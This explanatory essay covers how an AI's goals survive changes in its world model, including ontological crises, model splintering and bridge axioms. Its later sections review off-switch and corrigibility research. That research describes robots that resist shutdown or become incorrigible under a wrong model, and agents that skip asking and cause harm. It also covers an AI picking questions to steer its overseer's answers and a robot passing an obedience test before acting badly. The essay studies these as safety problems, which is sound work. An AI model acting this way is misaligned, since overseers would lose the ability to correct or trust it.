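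An agent's ontology is the set of states and entities it uses to model the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) describes an agent that replaces its ontology and finds that its goal has no definite meaning in the new one. He calls this an ontological crisis. In his example, an agent has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model without distinct atoms, it can't evaluate any outcome until the goal is translated into the new model.

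Designers can avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, since the possible readings stay the same whatever theory the agent holds. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people want changes in the world, and a reading is only a proxy that the agent may manipulate. The goal would also change whenever the agent got a better sensor, as the cleaning robot's did.

### De Blanc's map between two models

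De Blanc works with models that have a short list of states. For each action, a table gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a further table gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. He looks for a map φ that assigns every new state a probability distribution over the old ones. The value of a new state y is then the average value of the old states x that it maps to:

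U_new(y) = Σ φ(x | y) U_old(x)

To find φ, he compares the two models' predictions, which requires a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones. He starts with a new state, translates it into old states with φ, looks up where an action would lead in the old model, and translates the result back with ψ. If the maps are good, this result is close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and states that the maps pair up should produce similar sensor readings.

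The size of each mismatch is its Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q), which is zero when the distribution Q equals P and grows when Q gives little probability to something that P makes likely. A computer searches for the φ and ψ that minimise the total:

Σ [D(T₁‖ψT₀φ) + D(T₀‖φT₁ψ)] + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + D(A₀‖A₁ψ)

Here T is the table for an action, A is the table of sensor readings, 0 and 1 mark the old and new models, and the sum runs over all actions. Only the states' behaviour matters, not their names.

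De Blanc tests the method on an agent in a corridor that it believes has four positions, A to D. The agent can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The table shows the best map from ten runs of the search and the values that map gives to the original goal and to a different goal of standing at C.

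| New position | Steps to left end, right end | Old position it maps to | Value if the goal is D | Value if the goal is C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 4 | A | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | B | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2, 2 | B (0.503) or C (0.496) | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3, 1 | C | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4, 0 | D | 1 | 0 |

The map is ambiguous at position 3, the middle of the new corridor. In the old corridor, B was two steps from the right end and C was two steps from the left. Position 3 is two steps from both ends, so it resembles B and C equally. This makes no difference to an agent that wants to be at the right end, but an agent that wanted to be at C now gives position 3 half the value it gave C.

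The ambiguity also makes the old model a poor guide to the new corridor. If the agent steps right from position 3, it arrives at position 4, but translating into the old model and back gives position 4 a probability of only 0.36 and puts the agent at the right end about half the time. Translating the middle position to the other model and back recovers it only 28 per cent of the time, although de Blanc's remark that this process nearly recovers a state is true at the ends.

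In the old corridor, "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" described the same position. In the new one, they describe positions 5 and 4 respectively. De Blanc thinks the right end is the more plausible reading, though he concedes that someone might defend position 4. His method selects position 5 because the sensor reading there resembles the one at D and because stepping right from it has no effect. If the owner had put a charging point three steps from the left wall, position 5 would be the wrong translation.

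Because every new value is an average of old ones, no new state can be better than the best old state or worse than the worst. If the new model reveals a disaster that the old one couldn't represent, the agent can rank it no lower than the worst state in the old model. Averaging can also make the agent's values rise in steps. Suppose an agent scores one point for each kilometre of road it completes, and its new model divides each kilometre into ten segments. If every segment maps with certainty to the kilometre that contains it, the agent gains nothing by going from 9.0 to 9.9 km. A smooth scale would reward that progress and give the same average for each kilometre, but we can't tell from the old goal whether the owner wants that.

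De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. The search also found several local optima, so an agent that settled on a poor one might end up with a different goal. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same. It can translate a goal when the agent thinks of a better theory, but not when the agent gets a sharper camera whose readings have no entry in the old model. De Blanc leaves that case to others.

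### A diamond maker that discovers nuclei

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, poses the problem of specifying an agent that would make as much diamond as possible. He allows it vast computing power, and chooses diamond because physics seems to define it exactly. The related article *ontology identification* measures diamond as the number of carbon atoms with covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms. (Even this leaves some definitional uncertainty. Every molecule of neopentane, a gas at room temperature, contains one such atom, so a tank of the gas would count as part diamond.)

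Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. The AI's model represents a carbon atom as a type-6 object with a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The AI's goal is to maximise the number of type-6 objects whose lists contain four other type-6 objects. Experiments then reveal protons and neutrons. A person who wanted diamonds would probably decide that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along, and keep pursuing the same goal. The article calls this step "utility rebinding" and says that nobody has a formula for it. De Blanc's method may be a candidate, but only for models as small as the corridor.

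The AI's behavior depends on which hypotheses it can consider. If it can consider only universes made of indivisible atoms, no experiment will convince it that nuclei exist. Its simplest remaining explanation is a universe of indivisible atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates nuclear physics and sends the results to the AI's webcam. The AI would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe around that computer. It is hard to predict how it would act in our universe as a result.

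Critics of the idea of an ontological crisis make a similar point. If an agent's goal and its prior (the probabilities it starts with) use the same ontology, the agent can never abandon that ontology, so it can always evaluate its goal. This is a good reason to doubt that such an agent would freeze or behave at random, but it doesn't help the designers, because the goal they wrote no longer refers to real diamonds.

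The opposite design lets the AI consider any computer program that predicts its inputs. The AI can then represent any physics, but the programmers have no general way to find the diamonds inside an arbitrary program. They can only write a goal about its inputs, such as seeing pictures of diamonds, and the AI can achieve that by holding one in front of its webcam.

The article therefore suggests limiting the AI to hypotheses written in a language of objects and causes, which should be rich enough to describe new physics but orderly enough for a separate program to search. That program could look for things that bond with four similar things, or for whatever causes pictures of diamonds, and the designers could run it again after each change to the model. If the program found several candidates, the AI could ask its programmers. But the AI also has to find its programmers in the new model, and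 if its goal describes them as made of carbon atoms, finding them raises the same difficulty.

A new model can also introduce distinctions that the old goal doesn't cover. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons. The atomic model had only one kind of carbon, so the goal doesn't determine whether carbon-14 counts. Half of any carbon-14 turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years, which hardly matters to somebody who wants a ring but might matter to somebody who wants the diamond to last. De Blanc's method would match carbon-14 to atoms in the old model by comparing their behaviour. If the AI could test only chemical bonds, carbon-14 would map to carbon with near certainty. If the AI could also detect radioactive decay, no old atom would match carbon-14 well, and its value would depend on which mismatch the formula penalised least.

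*Ontology identification* compares translating a goal into a new world model with deciding how much to care about chimpanzees. Chimpanzee brains resemble human ones, but they have smaller frontal cortexes, and chimpanzees have no recursive language. Someone who has only ever had to value whole human minds could know these facts and still have to decide how much chimpanzees matter. If so, translating the goal is partly a decision about values, and using a formula to translate it settles that decision without anyone noticing.

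According to the article, the problem is likely to arise long before an AI discovers new physics, as soon as it finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds. A realistic agent would also switch between levels of detail, reasoning about wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry, and its goal would have to refer to the same things at every level.

### Features that stop agreeing

Stuart Armstrong, who with Levinstein proposed describing the world by billions of varied quantities, has generalised the problem as "model splintering". In his account, a model consists of a set of features, such as colour or pressure; a set of environments, which are the combinations of features the model covers; and a probability distribution that lets the agent infer some features from others. One model refines another if it predicts at least as well and if some map q from its environments to the old ones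 gives every old environment at least one new counterpart.

A new reward R* carries over the old reward R if it gives each new environment the same score as its old counterpart:

R*(e*) = R(q(e*))

Armstrong calls such an R* a refactoring. The refinement splinters the reward if there is no single natural refactoring, where "natural" means roughly that the rule is simple to state.

Suppose a robot learned to pick ripe tomatoes in a greenhouse where every ripe tomato was red and soft and every unripe one was green and hard. It had only a camera, and it scored one point for each red tomato. The owner then adds a touch sensor. For any weight w between 0 and 1, the reward

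w × (number of red tomatoes) + (1 − w) × (number of soft tomatoes)

agrees with every score the robot received in the greenhouse. The choice of w matters only when the robot goes outdoors and encounters other varieties. There it has time to pick one of three fields.

| Field | Score if redness counts | Score if softness counts | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 red, hard tomatoes | 100 | 0 | 0 |
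| 100 green, soft tomatoes | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 70 red, soft tomatoes | 70 | 70 | 70 |

One of Armstrong's remedies is a conservative mixture of the candidate rewards. Under the strictest version, the robot judges each field by its lower score, so it picks the third. But a robot that was 90 per cent sure that redness counts would expect 90 points from the first field, so picking the third would give up 20 points on average.

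Armstrong also suggests a measure of how badly a reward has splintered: the average of the best scores available under each candidate, minus the best score available under the averaged reward. If redness and softness are equally likely, the result is 100 − 70 = 30. Without the third field it rises to 100 − 50 = 50, and the lower scores are then all zero and give no guidance. At that point the robot should ask the owner, ideally about a tomato that scores differently under each candidate, such as a red, hard one. Armstrong warns that asking may stop helping if an AI can predict the answer to each question, since it could then choose the question that gets the answer it prefers.

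The order in which the robot learns can hide the ambiguity. If it first goes outdoors with only a camera, it extends "red" to every variety. By the time it gets a touch sensor, the goal already seems to be about colour. If it instead uses the new sensor on the original greenhouse tomatoes, it finds that "red" and "soft" fit equally well. Armstrong therefore recommends comparing each new model with the original training examples rather than with the last version of the goal.

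New detail doesn't always splinter a reward. If a better camera separated crimson from scarlet but all tomatoes of both shades were ripe, every simple refactoring would still give the same rewards. The definition's weak point is that it relies on simplicity, and Armstrong leaves open how to measure that. A reward that counts every red tomato except the one on the robot's left next Tuesday also fits the greenhouse data perfectly, so without a preference for simple rules, practically every refinement would splinter every reward.

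The same failure can occur without any refinement. A classifier that has seen only black cats and white dogs will misjudge a white cat, even though its camera and categories are unchanged. More varied training examples can help prevent this, whereas each change to the model itself calls for a check. The tomato robot's new sensor is also an advantage, because with only a camera the robot would have picked the hard red tomatoes without detecting any alternative.

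Armstrong thinks many moral words will splinter in this way. Happy people now usually smile, say they are happy, have friends, and remember yesterday. An AI that could greatly change people's lives might produce some of these traits without the others. He argues that no fact settles which of them "happiness" would then mean, although some answers, such as one that counts statues of happy people, are clearly worse than others.

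### Linking rules for a robot

Engineers avoid much of this trouble when they know both models in advance. *REBA* (Sridharan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that fetches objects in an office building using two models at once. It plans with a coarse model of rooms, for instance to go to the library, pick up a book and bring it back. The fine model divides each room into a grid of cells. The robot can directly observe which cell it is in and move to another cell in one step, but it can't do either with rooms.

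A "bridge axiom" connects the two models by specifying that a thing is in a room if it is in one of the room's cells. Suppose the robot carries a book from cell 2, in the office, to cell 5, in the kitchen. The axiom implies that the book is now in the kitchen, so the robot has met the coarse goal "book in the kitchen".

The fine model counts as a refinement only if every fine state contains exactly the facts of some coarse state and every coarse state has at least one fine version. The robot must also be able to carry out each coarse move as a series of fine moves, without passing through a third coarse state. Sridharan and colleagues prove that their fine model of the office meets these conditions, so the plan keeps its meaning when the robot breaks it into fine moves.

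They add rules about what the robot can observe. It can test for an object only in the cell where it is standing, and each test changes a record from "undetermined" to true or false. One sighting establishes that the book is in the library, but to establish that it isn't, the robot has to test every cell or find the book in another room. If the designer divided the library into 100 cells instead of 10, a negative result would take ten times as many tests but would mean the same thing. A food law that forbids "residue" has no comparable fixed list of tests that would establish that none is present.

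Real tests make mistakes, so the robot also calculates probabilities, and it treats a statement as certain once its probability is high enough, for example above 0.9. Suppose the book is in the library with probability 0.8 and a full search would miss it 5 per cent of the time. After one failed search, the probability that the book is elsewhere is

0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.83

which is too low. After a second independent search it is 99 per cent, and the robot can plan as though the book were elsewhere.

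Higher resolution may also reveal that an object has parts. In another example, a cup turns out to have a handle and a base, and the robot can grasp only the parts. Under new rules, the cup is in the robot's hand if either part is, and the cup is wherever its parts are. Some actions on the cup, such as filling it, have no equivalent for a part like the handle.

The designer has to write all these rules, and they hold only in situations the designer foresaw. If the cup's handle snapped off and the robot took the handle to the office, the rules would place the cup in both the office and the kitchen, although the coarse model allows it only one location. Somebody would have to decide whether a cup without a handle is still the cup. REBA reliably carries a goal from a coarse model to a fine one, but people have to match the two models first.

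### A judge with a coarser model than the AI

Designers often use people's judgements of an AI's behaviour to learn what those people want, but a judge's world model may be much coarser than the AI's. Judges watching a robot on video thought it had grasped an object when its hand was only between the object and the camera. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes working out what the judge believed. If designers know that the judge thought the robot had grasped the object, they can reward the robot for grasping rather than for blocking the camera.

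In their theory, a judge thinks in terms of features and gives each feature ω a value R(ω). After seeing an observation o, the judge believes that each feature is present to some degree, ε(o, ω), and gives the score

score = Σ ε(o, ω) R(ω)

A system that knows a judge's scores and beliefs can solve for the judge's values. Suppose the judge scores computer programs. A program that seems to work gets 5 if it is hard to read and 7 if it is easy to read, so working is worth 5 and readability is worth 2. If the judge never notices hidden flaws, ε for "hidden flaw" is always zero and its value drops out of every score. A value of −1 then fits the scores as well as −1,000 does, however many programs the judge sees. A single program in which the judge recognised a flaw could determine the value. If that program seemed to work, was hard to read and got −3, the flaw would be worth −8.

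Lang and Forré call this remaining freedom "ambiguity". They prove that it disappears if the judge's beliefs, taken together, cover all combinations of features that can occur. Otherwise the system needs other information about what the judge values.

In the main example, a robot hand and a button can each be in any of the four squares of a grid, which gives 16 states. A judge wants the robot to press the button. The judge ignores the scene's orientation and so distinguishes only three states: the hand is on the button, next to it or diagonally across from it. The judge watches from below and can't see how high the hand is, but can see when it presses the button.

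The scores determine the reward completely if the system uses the judge's three states, but not if it uses all 16 and allows any reward for pressing in each. For example, one reward consistent with the scores adds 1 for pressing beside the button in one row and subtracts 1 for pressing beside it in the other. The two presses look identical from below, so the judge considers them equally likely and the two terms cancel. A robot trained on this reward could earn as much by pressing empty air in the favoured row as by pressing the button.

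The system can also remove the ambiguity while keeping its finer model of 16 states, by requiring states that differ only by a rotation or reflection to have the same reward. This resembles the inheritance rule for the party host, and it helps here because the judge really doesn't care about orientation. If the system wrongly assumed that the judge was also indifferent to hidden flaws, it would fix their value at zero.

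In practice, nobody has a complete list of a judge's features. Lang and Forré show that the system can use its own features if a linear translation turns them into the judge's features and matches the judge's beliefs. In the grid, the translation counts the robot's button presses by adding up its presses in the four states where the hand is on the button. They suggest building such translations from large AI models but report no experiment.

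### Natural abstractions

The hope that such translations exist is related to the natural-abstraction hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, systems that model the same world well will arrive at many of the same high-level concepts, because only some information about one part of the world helps to predict other parts. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, and their collisions quickly make their exact positions useless for predicting anything at a distance, but temperature and pressure remain useful. An alien or an AI predicting whether a balloon will burst would probably need similar concepts.

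If diamond is a concept of this kind, a better model will still contain it in some form, and translating the goal means finding it. *Ontology identification* expresses a similar hope, that the best explanation of the AI's data will already include a category for diamond. Lang and Forré note that their linear translations resemble what sparse autoencoders do, which is turn a language model's internal activity into features people can interpret. If sparse autoencoders succeed, that would be evidence that human concepts can have simple counterparts in a very different system.

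The history of heat offers some support for the hypothesis, because the concept of temperature survived when caloric theory was replaced. A goal of keeping a tank at 60 °C would have meant nearly the same thing before and after. The history is also a warning, because scientists abandoned the concept of caloric even though many of them had shared it and found it useful. A designer might therefore prefer goals written in concepts that have already survived at least one change of theory.

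Even a shared concept can have unclear edges. Two systems could agree completely on what carbon is and still leave open whether a carbon-14 diamond counts. Also, the hypothesis is about concepts that help with prediction, but people may value things for other reasons. An AI could predict human behaviour very well using "says that they are happy" and "has friends" as separate concepts, without needing a single concept of happiness.

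### Learned systems without a list of states

All these methods need access to a model's states or features, but a neural network may contain no list of either. In many systems, the inputs and outputs stay fixed while training changes only the weights between them, so there is no obvious moment when one ontology replaces another.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) answers part of this objection. It aims to recover an environment's true dynamics (how likely each action is to lead from one state to another) from the behaviour of an agent that can pursue many different goals. The behaviour of an agent that acts at random wouldn't reveal these dynamics. Older theorems, such as Savage's, show only that a consistent agent behaves as if it had a world model and a utility function. Researchers may be able to fit both even to a random agent, so a successful fit doesn't show that the agent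 has learned anything.

A capable network may therefore contain a model even if nobody designed one. But to give the network a goal about diamonds, a designer would need to know which pattern inside it represents a diamond, and recovering how states lead to one another doesn't reveal that.

*Unintended Consequences* (2026), a theory of agents that revise their beliefs about cause and effect, treats utility as a separate variable in the model. It describes the assumption that the agent can always observe this variable as reasonable, though not essential. Such an agent can revise its beliefs about what affects its utility without losing track of the utility itself. The assumption suits a diner who tries an unfamiliar dish and knows whether it tastes good. An agent whose goal is to make diamonds has no such feeling, so somebody would have to build a gauge that measured the amount of diamond,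 and the goal would then depend on the gauge.

*OPINE-World* (2026) is a practical system that keeps goals and ontology side by side. It is an agent for the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, in whose games players must work out the rules for themselves. One part of the agent holds a plain-language description of the objects it has identified, their types and relations, partly understood rules, and a list of candidate goals. Other parts hold its uncertain beliefs and a Python program that predicts the effect and reward of each action. A planner chooses moves by running the program forward. The listed goals are hypotheses, so the agent can revise them along with its description of the objects.

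This is a sensible way to learn a goal that somebody else has already set. If the agent misidentifies the objects in a game and pursues the wrong goal, the game gives it no reward. But in the lengthened corridor, there is no outside score to show whether the owner wanted the right-hand end or the charging point.

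## Deference that rests on uncertainty about people's wishes

An agent that can't tell which end of the corridor its owner wanted could ask. Some AI safety researchers have tried to use this kind of uncertainty to make agents safer. If an agent's goal is to give a person what they want, and the agent is unsure what that is, it has a reason to let the person stop it. That reason weakens as the agent's model of the person improves, even if its sensors and the person judging the outcome stay the same.

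*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot considering an action that is worth V to a person. The person knows V, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, which yields V, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and let the person allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to maximize the value to the person, and asking does not reduce that value.

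### What the robot gains by asking

A robot that doesn't ask will act if V is positive on average and stop otherwise, so it expects max(E[V], 0). A perfectly informed person allows the action only when V is positive, so asking yields V or 0, whichever is larger. The gain from asking is

Δ = E[max(V, 0)] − max(E[V], 0)

This is never negative. When the average is positive, the gain equals the average harm that the person prevents.

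If the robot's belief is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the first term is

E[max(V, 0)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

where Φ is the function used for the motor oil and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z. With μ = 1 and σ = 2, this is 0.691 + 2 × 0.352, or about 1.40, and the gain is 0.40. With σ = 0.5, it is 0.977 + 0.5 × 0.054, or about 1.004, and the gain is only 0.004.

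Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e. A wrong choice either blocks a benefit or permits a harm, so it loses |V|. Asking is then worthwhile only if e is less than Δ/E|V|.

| Standard deviation of the robot's belief (mean 1) | Chance that the action is harmful | Gain from asking a perfect judge | Error rate that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 | 22% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.08 | 7% |
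| 0.5 | 2% | 0.004 | 0.4% |

If a person is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the robot asks when σ is 2. When σ is 0.5, the person's mistakes would lose 0.010 on average and the gain from asking is only 0.004, so the robot acts without asking. It stops asking when σ falls below about 0.58.

The robot asked because its model of the person was imprecise, not because deferring was its goal. As the model improves, the robot asks about a narrower range of actions, much as a guard band narrows with a better gauge. Designers who tested it when σ was 2 could easily conclude that its goal was to defer to people, since it would have deferred even to somebody who was wrong one time in five.

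A constant error rate is a harsh assumption, because people tend to take more care when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore study a person who allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−V/β)), where e is now the base of natural logarithms and a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 0.25, the person wrongly blocks an action worth 1 about 1.8 per cent of the time, so a robot that knew the action was worth exactly 1 would lose 0.018 on average by asking. They prove that, in general, deferring is optimal for a robot with no uncertainty only if the person never errs.

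Whether the robot asks depends on both the spread of its belief and its confidence that the action is good. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses an assistant that can book a hotel for its owner, Alice, or ask her first. If the value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, booking is worth 10 on average and asking is worth 18. By the formula above, asking is worthwhile unless Alice's answers are wrong more than about 31 per cent of the time. If the range is equally wide but runs from −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking 40.5, and an error rate above about 1.2 per cent makes the assistant book without asking. The answers might be wrong because the assistant mishears Alice or because she is deceiving herself about what she wants.

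This is consistent with Good's theorem about free information, because by deferring the assistant also gives up the decision. If it could hear Alice's answer and then choose for itself, it would lose nothing by listening. But with an error rate of 2 per cent, it would book the hotel even after hearing "no", because booking would still be worth about 2.8 on average. Neth adds that a real AI might not meet the theorem's conditions, for example because exact updating on evidence takes too much computation.

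### Less asking can be the right result

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch. If the robot's belief is accurate, it stops asking once asking would leave the person worse off.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) find the same trade-off in a robot that learns a person's preferences from a series of orders. If the person sometimes gives a poor order, a robot that acts on its estimate of those preferences can do better than one that always obeys. The learning robot obeys less often over time, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person.

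This is a good defence of a robot with an accurate model. But people also want an off switch in case the model is wrong, and a robot's confidence doesn't show whether it is. Suppose the robot believes that V is about 1, with σ = 0.5, but the action is actually worth −10. The robot calculates that acting without asking is better by about 0.006, so it acts and does harm of 10 that the person would almost certainly have prevented.

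### Learning with a wrong model

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines what happens when a programming error gives the robot the wrong model. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the theory behind the off-switch game, a robot shares a person's goal but has to learn what it is. In Carey's example, a risky plan is worth 2 − 52θ to the person and a safe one is worth 1. The person knows whether θ is 0 or 1, but the robot considers the two equally likely. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus.

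With the error, the robot values the risky plan at 2 or 54, so it chooses that plan whatever the person orders. The plan is actually worth −50 when θ is 1, which happens 5 per cent of the time and lowers the average result by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so no way of giving orders can make the average positive.

Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot values shutdown at 0 and expects more from continuing. Learning more about θ doesn't help either, because the disastrous plan looks more attractive to the robot as the evidence that θ is 1 gets stronger. The earlier theorems don't apply to this robot because they assume it draws correct conclusions about the person's preferences.

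If the robot must obey the shutdown command, the person can order the safe plan and shut the robot down if it does something else, which gives an average result of 0.9. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that would work even if they made serious mistakes elsewhere. The robot must also have no incentive to remove the module or avoid situations where it applies, and Carey finds that simple adjustments to the robot's rewards don't reliably ensure this.

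### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky's objection, known as "fully updated deference", applies even if the person never makes mistakes. In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about the person's wishes only by proposing an action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might prefer to learn from those first and make the decision itself.

Suppose an AI considers two goals equally likely to be what people want. Achieving the right one is worth 1 and achieving the wrong one is worth 0. If people switch the AI off, it expects what they achieve without it to be worth 0.6. Acting on a guess has an expected value of 0.5, so the AI prefers shutdown to guessing. But if it could stay on, find out which goal is right and then pursue it, it would expect 1. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

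If one of the two goals is what people want, they also do best when the AI stays on. If neither is, the AI will become certain of something false and will no longer be willing to be switched off. The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is uncertain only about the colour, so once people have told it which they prefer, it has no further reason to defer to them.

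The post also reports an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper. Russell replied that the example requires an AI that gave every goal except coloured paperclips a probability of zero from the start. An AI that starts with a weak prior, which rules out very little, would gradually converge on what people want, acting cautiously and asking permission while it learned. He added that an AI whose final goal was 0.1 per cent off would still give people at least 99.9 per cent of the value they could have had, probably far more than they could achieve unaided.

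Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops learning when it no longer expects more evidence to be worth gathering, which can happen well before it is certain. He expects that by then, any learning rule people can write today would have settled on an average goal far from human values. With a perfect rule, people would never need to switch the AI off, but the AI still wouldn't let them correct a mistake in the rule.

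The post concludes that they disagree mainly about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that no evidence would correct. Russell's figure of 99.9 per cent also depends on what kind of error remains. A small error in the weight of something people value may do little harm, but leaving it out could do a great deal, as with the political cost missing from the epidemic reward.

### Keeping the uncertainty honest

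Russell's weak prior can restore a good deal of deference. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5 and a person who is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the robot would lose about 0.006 on average by asking. If it also allows a one-in-a-thousand chance that its model has missed something and the action is worth −10, it now asks. Asking would prevent an average loss of 9.9 in that unlikely case, which adds 0.0099 to the expected gain from asking. The extra doubt lowers the robot's estimate of the action's average value only slightly, from 1 to 0.989.

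Milli and colleagues' simulations support using broad models. Robots that considered extra features the person didn't care about obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, and still learned to do better than a purely obedient robot. Robots whose models left out features the person did care about obeyed too little, and sometimes did worse than if they had always obeyed.

Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys for a trial period and checks how often its model would have led it to follow a first order. If that isn't nearly always, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. Carey shows that this test can fail when the robot's model is too coarse. A robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one treats them as the same action, so it predicts the person's choices perfectly, passes the test and then performs the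 bad one. A finer model that separated the two actions would let the robot follow the order correctly.

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. The estimated chance of a missed disaster has to fit the evidence too, which is difficult because nobody has thought of the disaster.

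Broad priors are also hard to compute with, though perhaps less so than they once were. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites AssistanceZero, a system that helps people in the video game Minecraft while considering more than 10^400 possible goals. Even a very broad prior may not include a correct description of what a person wants. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that an agent can be unsure which utility function a person has without doubting that the person has one. If people's wishes conflict or change depending on how somebody asks about them, no utility function in the prior is correct.

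### When each side sees only part of the situation

In the original game, the person knows everything the robot does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their main example, an AI has some code for deleting files. The AI can see whether the code is legacy or modern, but only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

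| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the user does best to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The AI therefore does better by sometimes not asking, even though the user is perfectly rational and both want the same thing. If the AI could also tell the user which code it had, it could always ask, and the user could approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2.

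Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer to a person who knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. Between these extremes, the AI may defer less when the person is better informed, or more when the AI itself is. In another version of the example, the operating system may be 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. When the user sees only the first digit, the AI does best to ask about both kinds of code. When the user sees the full number, the AI does best to ask about only one kind and run the other without asking. The user can then tell from a request which code the AI has, and can block it only on the version where it would crash the computer. The average result rises from 1 to 1.33, even though the AI asks less often.

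Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot whose sensors show that a shelf is about to give way. Its operator can't see this and puts the chance of a hazard at 30 per cent. Fetching an item is worth 430 to her on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. Her expected value is therefore 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would let the robot proceed. Asking her carries a penalty of 100. If she treats the request as routine, she will approve it, so the robot does better not to ask and goes ahead with the dangerous grasp.

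The robot is still unsure how much the operator minds accidents, so uncertainty about her wishes isn't enough to make it defer. Asking is useful only if her answer depends on what the robot has found. If both know that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, she learns of the hazard from the request and stops the grasp. Tong also shows that an operator who at first ignores this signal can learn over repeated rounds, either from the accidents or from the requests.

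### Deference as a separate goal

Some recent proposals don't derive deference from uncertainty. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the off-switch result assumes the AI is already trying to do what a person wants, which nobody knows how to guarantee. It offers a way to modify any goal so that the agent accepts changes to that goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) says that training an AI to defer could plausibly make deference stable, but only if the habit carries over to situations unlike those in training.

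*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps uncertainty but, as its title indicates, adds incomplete preferences, which leave some options unranked, and non-Archimedean utilities, which let one consideration outrank another however large the second becomes.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses a similar ranking. Its agent has five separate scores for deferring, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. Waiting for a person's decision scores 1 on the first, and acting alone scores −1. The weight on this score is so large that no gain on the others can make up for acting alone. The agent therefore asks whenever it can, regardless of how precise its model is or what each side can see.

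This removes the dependence on resolution, but the agent also defers when it shouldn't. The car with this goal would wait for the toddler's permission. Nayebi proves that an agent can defer to people without benefiting them, and the reverse. His agent is guaranteed to do no harm on average only if shutting down is harmless on average and the person stops every action they should expect to be worse than shutdown. If developers have to learn the five scores from data, the guarantee also weakens in proportion to the errors in what the agent learns, so it depends on the quality of the examples and judgements people supply.

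## AI systems more accurate than their answer keys

Developers often replace the human judge with an answer key. A benchmark, a standard set of questions for comparing AI models, comes with answers its authors believe to be right, and a program checks whether each response matches. Many training methods also reward a model for matching an answer key. Both uses measure the model against the key, including any mistakes its authors made.

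While a model gets most questions wrong, the same improvements help it match the answer key and be correct. Once it makes about as few mistakes as the people who wrote the key, the two goals require different improvements.

### A key that is wrong on 5 per cent of questions

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and its key is wrong on 50 of them. The answers are long numbers, so a model almost never arrives at the key's wrong answer by accident. If the model answers a fraction a of the questions correctly, and does equally well on the 50 faulty ones, then

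score = 0.95a

| Questions answered correctly | Score | Answers marked wrong | Number of these that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 38% | 620 | 20 (3%) |
| 80% | 76% | 240 | 40 (17%) |
| 96% | 91.2% | 88 | 48 (55%) |
| 98% | 93.1% | 69 | 49 (71%) |
| 100% | 95% | 50 | 50 (100%) |

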